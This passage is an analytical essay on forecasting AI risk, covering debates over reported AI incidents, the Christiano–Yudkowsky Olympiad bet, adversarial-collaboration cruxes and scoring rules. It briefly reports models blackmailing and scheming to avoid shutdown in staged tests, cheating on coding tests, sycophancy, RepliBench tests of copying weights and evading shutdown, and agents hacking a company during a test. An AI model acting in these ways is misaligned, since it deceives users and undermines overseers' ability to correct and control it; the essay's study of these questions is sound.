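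- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, and unlike what one would expect if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviors are distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better, and so supports the opposite conclusion.

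Each side compares the theory of alien drives with a different rival, so both could be partly right. The table gives a rough judgment of how probable each incident was under each of the three theories.

| Incident | Alien drives | Human drives | Easy to make AI nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and scheming | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Killing to survive, in a staged scenario | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
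| Cheating on coding tasks | Likely | Likely | Fairly unlikely |
| "MechaHitler" | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Sycophancy | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Users' delusions | Likely | Likely | Possible |

Human writing is full of people who blackmail and kill to save themselves, so a model that had learned to act like us might well do the same in a scene that invites it. Cheating on coding tasks is slightly better evidence of alien drives. When developers reward a model for passing tests, it may learn to pass tests instead of writing the program the user wanted, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in this way. But students graded by exam also cheat. Sycophancy has a similar cause, since people tend to approve of answers that flatter them. Millions of people talk to chatbots every day, and some would become delusional whatever the chatbots were like. To use these cases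 as evidence, we would need to know how often chatbot users become delusional and how often they would anyway.

The Grok incident is harder to judge. S.K., a commenter who replied to the Mechanize essay, points out that nobody had tried to trick the model. The alleged cause was an instruction from its developers not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing a robot Hitler. This counts against the human-drives theory if the theory is that models behave like typical people. If the theory is only that models can imitate anyone who appears in human writing, Grok's behavior is unsurprising. But people have done almost every kind of harm and written fiction about the rest, so this looser version would be about as hard to contradict as the theory that Barnett and colleagues criticize.

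Strange behavior with no obvious human purpose would separate the two theories better than harmful behavior does. S.K.'s example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that took on a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. sees the same quirk in two Claude models, which tend to drift into a kind of spiritual bliss. This evidence probably favors the theory of alien drives, though not by much. That theory predicts that models will pursue something odd, but not spirals in particular, and the large amount of mystical writing in internet training data could also explain the behavior.

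Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about human drives, that wouldn't settle the harm claim. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favor making humans more intelligent, should also accept superintelligent AI with a similar moral character. Another commenter on the Forum disagreed, saying that a single superintelligent human would probably have selfish preferences and so would also carry a high risk of disaster. S.K. adds that if AI had human drives, aligning it might be no easier than stopping the Germans from adopting Nazism would have been. The six incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably get the behavior they want, but they hardly help us choose between two explanations for that.

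We also can't multiply six likelihood ratios as if the incidents were independent. Yudkowsky and Soares chose them after the fact from an enormous number of conversations. Even if AI were nearly always good, we would expect someone to find six bad examples.

Barnett and colleagues put more weight on the other conversations. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, yet we rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone, the behavior they say the theory would most naturally predict. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these models are "noisy sources of evidence". Companies train a chatbot until it says it is friendly, so the claim reveals little about its goals.

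The strength of this reply depends on small differences in how often models with good goals and models with alien goals would be friendly. Suppose a model with alien goals would be friendly in 99 percent of conversations, and a model with good goals in 99.9 percent. One friendly conversation would favor good goals by only about 1.01 to 1, but a thousand in a row would favor them by about 8,500 to 1. If training instead makes both kinds of model friendly equally often, no number of friendly conversations would help distinguish them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the rates to be nearly equal. That seems plausible for polite conversation, which companies train very heavily, but less so for what models do when they use new tools on long tasks, where training has covered fewer of the situations.

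S.K. suggests that the rates might be equal there too, because no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by showing its hostility. But if hostile models hide what they want, we should be surprised to catch one blackmailing an engineer, which makes this explanation hard to square with counting the blackmail as evidence. A defender can say that today's models hide their goals imperfectly. Then some of them should reveal those goals in ordinary use as well, and Barnett and colleagues are entitled to ask how often that has happened.

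They also compare the models to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous or he might be planning to poison everyone, and most possible reasons for sharing cookies may not be generous. Still, nobody takes the possibility of poison seriously without specific evidence of a plot. This is a good reply to anyone who finds friendly talk alarming because it is uninformative, since discounting evidence of safety leaves the probability of danger unchanged. But we trust the coworker because we know many people and hardly any of them poison their colleagues, and we have no such record for superintelligent AI. The two sides are again disagreeing about how likely danger was before considering the evidence.

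Barnett and colleagues also argue in the essay that Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment long before language models existed, and didn't predict that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly. If capable, friendly AI was unlikely under their 2010 theory, its arrival is evidence against that theory, even though the version in the 2025 book allows for it. To know how strong that evidence is, we would need a probability that they wrote down in 2010.

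### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a smoother transition to advanced AI, found it surprisingly hard to identify an event to which they assigned different odds. Yudkowsky suggested three things that looked likelier to him if Christiano was right: average programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and thought that $10 trillion would be spent only after people had already faced the danger. He was willing to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was too close to ending for a four-year doubling to happen first, when the winnings would be of little use to him. They also looked for something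 that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for their bet. In this annual contest, some of the world's best school students have two days to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

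| Result by 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio for Yudkowsky | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | 67% for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 0.91 | 48% for Yudkowsky |

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought that a gold medal at the Olympiad probably wouldn't happen, so an observer could learn much only if it did. Christiano regretted this and would have preferred odds closer to even. If one forecaster says a third and the other says two-thirds, either result favors one forecaster over the other by a factor of 2. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster would take about 13 independent bets of that kind on average. With odds like those on the Olympiad, it would take about 87 if Yudkowsky's numbers were correct.

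Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that two of the company's systems reached that standard in 2024. Christiano had said beforehand that silver wouldn't count. A year later, at one point before the contest, the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* still put the chance of gold at 45 percent.

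Then, in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores. Google's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI ran its own test without entering, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that its model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, with no tools or internet (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). Christiano had written in advance that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

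Given the recorded odds, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as the other man on questions like this one. His 16 percent also did better than the 2.3 percent that superforecasters gave to a similar question, by a factor of about 7.

One reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested a factor nearer to 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. People want to know whose model of AI is right, but the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking. In 2025, before that year's contest, Christiano added that his first guess had been much more extreme. He had raised it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any progress in AI, so he didn't consider the first guess a mistake about AI forecasting. Yudkowsky had also picked the topic because it was where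 they disagreed most, so it wasn't representative of Christiano's forecasts. Christiano thought overestimating the problems' difficulty had also lowered his final figure. But he didn't think this was the main explanation, because public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

He had also written down how winning or losing would change his other forecasts. Gold might raise his estimate of the chance of *transformative AI* (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25 percent to 40. It might also raise his estimate for a *hard takeoff*, a very sudden jump to overwhelming ability, from 30 percent to 50. He had given gold an 8 percent chance, so by the law of expected evidence, a failure to win it should have lowered the first estimate to 23.7 percent and the second to 28.3.

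Observers disagreed about how impressive the medal was. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, the five scored between 5 and 25 and the sixth scored 50. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that even gold might show nothing new if the problems required little creativity. The blogger Zvi (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, found the result alarming because general-purpose language models had achieved it without tools, which he took as a sign of large gains in other kinds of reasoning.

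The bet's result still stands despite Epoch's argument, which compares the medal with what AI could do in the spring of 2025. The bet dates from 2021, so progress since then counts whether it became visible in May or in July. But Epoch's details support part of Christiano's view. He had thought that gold was possible in a year of easier problems and that language models were very unlikely to solve the hardest combinatorics problems. The unsolved sixth problem was in combinatorics, and he had given an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem.

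The bet is evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and therefore about the arrival claim. Christiano said it tested little about the deep nature of intelligence, or about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people already work. It isn't evidence about the harm claim, because a model could write the same five proofs whether its drives were alien, human or helpful. The medal is therefore equally likely under Barnett's view of what AI will want and under Yudkowsky's.

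## Agreeing in advance on what would change minds

When Christiano bet on the Olympiad, he also wrote down how much a gold medal would change his forecasts of transformative AI. Forecasters call a question like the one about the medal a *crux*. Its answer would change a person's view of a later outcome, and it *resolves* early, meaning that it can soon be settled as true or false by a rule stated in advance.

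People who argue about AI tend to name events that would shock them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls such an event a *red flag*. One example is a pair of incidents before 2030 in which AIs kill large and growing numbers of people. The median skeptic in the study would then raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 0.1 percent to 1.3 percent, but gave the incidents only a 1 in 400 chance of happening. That skeptic will almost certainly have learned very little from the question by 2030. To be a good crux, a question needs a fair chance of going either way as well as a large effect on the forecast.

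### The value of information

The *value of information* combines these two requirements in one number. Call the later outcome U (here, an AI catastrophe by 2100) and the crux C. The following formula gives the same values as the Forecasting Research Institute's worked examples:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

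D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose a forecaster's score is the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happens. If *p* is the right probability, D is how much better she can expect to score with *p* than with *q*. The value of information is therefore how much she expects learning the answer to the crux to improve her score.

In one of the institute's examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, the law of expected evidence requires her to lower it to 15.7 percent. The distance from 20 percent to 28 is 0.0080, and from 20 to 15.7 it is 0.0027. Weighting these by 0.35 and 0.65 gives a value of 0.0045.

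That number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the value of a perfect crux, a question whose answer would let Alice know for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 20 percent chance, a perfect crux is worth 0.217. Alice's question is worth 2.08 percent of that, which made it about as good as the better questions in the study.

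The researchers chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18. But D is still nearly nine times larger for the second move. The first move scores higher only when D is divided by its maximum, at about 4.9 percent against 0.8 percent. That maximum is small for a person at 0.1 percent, who is already almost sure of the answer and has little left to learn.

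### Updates that the arithmetic rules out

Molly Hickman, a co-author of the study, has published an example in which two forecasters consider a possible cyberattack. One, a skeptic, puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. She thinks the attack has a 1 percent chance of happening and says that if it did, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand.

These three numbers can't all be right. One percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so she thinks an attack followed by a catastrophe is ten times as likely as a catastrophe of any kind. An attack could raise her estimate to at most one in ten thousand, and only if she thinks a catastrophe is impossible without the attack. If she is sure she would move to one in a thousand, her current estimate should be at least one in 100,000, or she should think the attack much less likely.

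Hickman's concerned forecaster starts at 10 percent, gives the attack an 80 percent chance, and would move to 10.2 percent if it happened. This is consistent only if he would fall to 9.2 percent without an attack, four times as far as he would rise with one. The 80 percent chance of being at 10.2 contributes 8.16 of his 10 percentage points, so the 20 percent chance of no attack must contribute the remaining 1.84, which is 20 percent of 9.2.

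The same limit applies to every skeptic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever putting it above 1 percent. So a critic who says "show me the evidence and I'll be very worried" must either think the evidence is very unlikely to appear or already be more worried than he has admitted.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the risk if each crux happened and calculated the risk if it didn't. They had to discard only 13 answers, or 2 percent, as incoherent, but even a coherent answer can be a poor guide to what a person will do.

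### Eight weeks of argument

The study ran in April and May 2023 as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence should change each of their minds. The 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

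The skeptics read a long case for taking AI risk seriously and questioned specialists, including some from DeepMind. Members of the two groups argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view before looking for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They were forecasting an *existential catastrophe* caused by AI before 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

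| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and officials were beginning to talk about regulation.

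In an earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters also barely changed each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that some readers suspected the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. This time each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the people who held them. The concerned participants knew that skeptics think killing everyone is hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong. The skeptics knew that the other side thinks nobody can yet align a very capable AI and that companies have reasons to hurry. Being able to restate an argument doesn't prove deep understanding, but it makes simple ignorance of the other side's case an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

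Such results may be normal for adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said that no one's had, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but the AI forecasters had only arguments, so the list of questions is the more useful product of their eight weeks.

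### The best crux they found

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions that each forecaster answered in about ten minutes, and asked for roughly an hour's work on four. Nearly all the questions resolve by 2030.

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down when operating "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next most successful question was the best for seven pairs.

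Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for one typical pair, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

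If evaluators find the abilities, Blake hardly moves and Yael becomes more worried, so they end up further apart. They come closer only if evaluators find nothing. To average the two cases, the researchers gave the finding a probability of about 22 percent, between Blake's and Yael's. They report an expected gap of 21.5 points, which is 1.2 points, or about 5 percent, less than before. (A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7, a fall of 1.0. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably explains the difference.)

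The question is very relevant but closes little of the gap, partly because of the law of expected evidence. Yael cannot expect her own forecast to fall on average, and by her probabilities the expected gap stays at exactly 22.7 points. By Blake's probabilities, it falls to 20.9, because Blake thinks the reassuring result is more likely than Yael does. In general, two people who give a crux the same probability cannot expect its answer to narrow the distance between them, however strongly they would react to it. They can expect that only if they disagree about how likely each answer is as well as what it would mean.

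The institute invented an example to show how well this could work. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob puts it at 40 percent. They agree that extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent likely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance, and Bob gives it 44 percent. Almost their whole dispute is about growth, so it would be over by 2030. Participants in the real study found no disagreement like that with their opponents.

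Nearly all the participants said that the evaluators' finding would change their forecasts, so the objection that dangerous AI cannot be tested for in advance is, taken strictly, wrong. But a few years of observation is unlikely to settle the matter. For half of the concerned participants, even their own best question was worth less than about 5 percent of a perfect crux, and for half of the skeptics the figure was less than about 10 percent.

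The researchers didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises at once, which might change their minds much more. We can't work this out by adding up their answers to the separate questions, because models that can copy themselves can probably also do many of the other things on the list.

### Questions that push people apart

Some questions that feature heavily in public debate were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if the American economy grew by 4 percent a year or more, if a law required companies to test an AI before releasing it, or if AI became a partisan issue.

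A much larger economic change, world growth above 15 percent in some year before 2070, did matter to many of them, but they disagreed about how. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Unless the two groups record their views beforehand, both can claim the same boom as support.

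Each group's most informative question before 2030 was about the views of people on its own side. Concerned participants would lower their estimate from 25 percent to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers said that their own estimates had halved, but the median skeptic's estimate would not change. Skeptics would change their estimates most if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction by AI at 5 percent or higher.

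A participant who trusts certain researchers' reasoning can sensibly think that if those researchers change their minds, they must have seen something important, though perhaps some of this is tribal. But asking whether they will change their minds can't settle a dispute between people who trust different experts. In the study, the question was expected to widen the gap. One concerned participant would lower her estimate from 30 percent to 15 if the researchers changed their minds and raise it to about 34 if they didn't, while the skeptic paired with her would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought a change of mind unlikely, so they could expect to end up further apart.

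The two groups cared about different remaining questions, in line with their arguments. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment. If a theoretical solution were agreed on by 2030, their median forecast would fall from 25 percent to 2 percent, but the median skeptic's forecast would not change. Skeptics cared more about demonstrations of harm, such as an AI interfering with an election on its own initiative, and about whether anyone was developing technology that could kill everyone.

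### Agreement over a longer period

The two groups agreed on something close to the arrival claim, that AI will probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the concerned participants 88 percent. The skeptics doubted that such AI would kill everyone so soon, and several thought that it would still lack physical abilities or that people would choose not to deploy it widely.

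The organizers then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When one of the bad outcomes first happens | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

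(The columns don't add up to 100 percent because each figure is a separate median.)

Over the full thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30 percent and the concerned participants put it at 40. Those forecasts are much closer than the groups' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, which differed by a factor of more than 150. The later question covered a longer period and added milder outcomes, and these changes had different effects. With the milder outcomes included, the concerned participants' forecast for the period before 2100 was 35 percent and the skeptics' was 7.6 percent. This cut the ratio between the groups to less than 5 but brought them no closer in percentage points, leaving them 27 points apart. Extending the period to a thousand years narrowed the gap to 10 points.

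The groups also gave very different dates for when AI will replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never". This suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed. It is reasonable to expect people to fix problems as they arise if you expect four centuries of warning, but not if you expect two decades. The difference in dates also explains why the questions for 2030 did so little to resolve the disagreement. Someone who expects trouble in the 2200s would predict seven years without disaster, and someone who expects it in the 2040s would not find them very surprising.

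The thousand-year figures deserve much less weight than the rest. The participants called their long-range forecasts speculative, and nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology even as far as 2100.

### Interviewing people to find better questions

The collaborators may just not have thought of the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a second study at the institute, tested a more systematic way to find them. The researchers interviewed 24 people, of whom 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening. An event could also depend on an earlier one, as in "if AI systems are running companies by 2030, will one of them have seized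 money by 2050?" The answers form a branching diagram, which gives the method its name.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions with exact rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their views. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions.

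| Source | Question | Share of a perfect crux |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| Interviews | AI takes away many people's assets, vote, movement or other basic freedoms | 3.55% |
| Interviews | Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Platforms | Success of "superalignment", the effort to align AI smarter than humans | 0.28% |
| Platforms | A long-standing bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
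| Platforms | Brain emulation | 0.23% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 40 such studies (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

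The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms. Their users pick questions that interest them, and few are trying to learn about extinction. The 13 questions had also been filtered, unlike the platforms' questions. But the result still shows that popularity is a poor guide to what would change a forecast, and that asking people directly works better. About 20 percent of the interview questions concerned concrete harms from AI, compared with 7 percent of those on the platforms.

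The measure of how informative a question is also depends on quick guesses about very small probabilities by eight people, nearly all of them skeptical. With so few raters, one or two unusual answers can change an average a great deal. The collaboration, with 22 participants, had the same weakness. Only a handful of its questions still ranked clearly above the others once chance was taken into account. Because the organizers chose participants for their extreme views, neither study shows what AI researchers in general believe.

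The most informative event in the table was one in which AI has already killed a great many people. The value of information doesn't account for how much damage an event does or how much time it leaves to act.

### Which cruxes have come close by late 2026

Most of the questions are still open, since their deadline is 2030. Some of the events are no nearer than they were in 2023. Skeptics said they would halve their estimate if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, but investment has risen. An enforced international pause of at least six months would also have reassured them slightly, but the slowdown that several companies have endorsed this autumn would not count because it is voluntary.

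The answer to the question about copying, resources and shutdown has changed the most. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published RepliBench, which tests the abilities a model would need to replicate on its own. The tests cover getting money and computing power, copying out a model's *weights* (the numbers produced by training that define the model), installing copies elsewhere, and keeping them running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions.

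The testers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. This is good progress on the first ability in the crux, partial progress on the second and little on the third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and time horizons on METR's tasks have grown so much since then that the 2025 results are probably a poor guide to current systems.

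But better scores on the separate tasks would not by themselves resolve the question. Evaluators have to conclude that a model has all three abilities outside the laboratory, and the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Avoiding shutdown could mean renting space from several cloud companies, so that when one copy stops another starts. It could also mean breaking into well-guarded computing centers and hiding there, which is far harder. One skeptic raised this problem in 2023, objecting that models might have the abilities in the weak form of "Yes, but only barely". If evaluators announce a positive result in 2028, a skeptic who had imagined the harder version could truthfully say that this wasn't what he meant.

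The second study has a similar problem with a question about power-seeking. The question resolves as true if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it does something such as hacking or infiltrating important systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI moved to contain them. The hacking seems to qualify, but it's less clear whether containing the agents counts as trying to disable the AI, especially since the company kept using the underlying model. A forecaster who has promised to change her mind based on this question needs to know who will decide how it resolves.

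Most of what is known about whether people keep such promises comes from the eight weeks of the collaboration, and it is not very encouraging. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts. Then politicians and the public began to pay attention to AI, and several of these participants lowered their estimates substantially. One went from 60 percent to 30, partly for this reason. They could fairly answer that a general change in attitudes matters more than any single law, but none of the questions had captured that change.

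The forecasts also depended on how long participants spent thinking. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly incidents, their median forecast after such incidents was 37 percent, well above their initial forecast. When they spent an hour, it was 17 percent, well below their initial forecast, presumably because some of them now expected that disasters of that size would frighten governments into acting. Even after an hour, one participant put the risk after such incidents at 90 percent and another at 6 percent.

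Writing cruxes down is still useful. Without the participants' earlier answers, nobody would know that they had misjudged what would change their minds. But saying "this would change my mind" is itself a forecast about one's own future beliefs, and a forecast made quickly may be badly wrong.

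## Judging forecasts that cannot be checked in time

By 2030 the participants in the adversarial collaboration will know whether evaluators have found the abilities they asked about, but not whether 20 percent was a better forecast of catastrophe by 2100 than 0.12 percent. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Otherwise, someone can compare them in 2101, when almost everyone who made them will be dead. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

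Forecasters have therefore looked for other ways to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. These methods are all substitutes for an ordinary score, so it helps to understand first what an ordinary score can show.

### What a track record can show

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero.

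Both scores are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster can expect her best result only by reporting what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die roll to show how a score can fail to be proper. If a forecaster's score were the probability she gave to what happened, she would do better on average by giving a six a 5 percent chance than by giving it the true 17 percent.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who says 99.9 percent instead of 99 percent gains 0.009 points if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. If she gives zero probability to something that then happens, her score is minus infinity, and later correct forecasts cannot raise it.

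But neither score is a good measure of how well someone judges very small probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor show this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Two forecasters, F and G, are asked about various events and know the true probability of each. These probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. F always reports the true probability, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1 percent.

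F is the better forecaster, but only one question in a hundred is about an event unlikely enough for G's habit to matter. On those questions F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.0025 on average, or 0.000025 per question over the whole set. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, more than ten thousand times F's average advantage over the whole set. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95 percent chance of getting the better score. With the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes 1 percent from one in a million, each would have to answer about a trillion.

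These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. On the same assumptions, F would then need only about 100,000 questions with either score. Only about a thousand of those would concern events with less than a 1 percent chance, and an organizer could ask only those. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such overestimates "simply empirically undetectable". But a thousand settled questions about rare events is still far more than any forecasting tournament is likely to offer. Metaculus doesn't let users forecast a probability below 0.1 percent, so a user who believes that an event has a one-in-a-million chance can't record that forecast.

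A good record therefore gives us almost no reason to prefer one person's estimate of 1 percent to another's of one in a million, or the reverse. The argument has less force against estimates of 10 percent or more. If G never went below 10 percent, Narayanan and Kapoor's formulas would require about ten thousand questions for the logarithmic score and a million for the Brier score, and about a thousand would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones. Similarly, suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters. If her figures are right, the chance that none happens is only 0.5 percent, so if none did, that would be strong evidence against her figures. If she had given each disaster 1 percent, the chance that none happens would be 61 percent.

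Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score pushes estimates of extinction upward, because it penalizes an unsure forecaster more for a number that is too low. This doesn't seem to me to be a bias. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent should report the average, 0.505 percent. That is much closer to the higher figure in ratio terms, but if she faced many such questions, the events would happen about 0.505 percent of the time.

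Their more basic objection is that forecasting skill may not transfer from one subject to another. If an excellent forecaster of elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her, because her record on elections doesn't show that she knows anything about aliens. It is partly an empirical question whether skill at forecasting AI over three years carries over to forecasting extinction over eighty, and one tournament has begun to collect data on it.

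### Trusting the people who were right about the near future

The Forecasting Research Institute organized the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters took part from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the institute wrote up the AI forecasts, including the median probabilities that AI would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
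|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

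| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each row. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the product would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, because improvements in the same few language models produced all of them. In the extreme case where one surprise explains all four, the evidence favors the experts no more than a single row does, by a factor of between 2 and 4.

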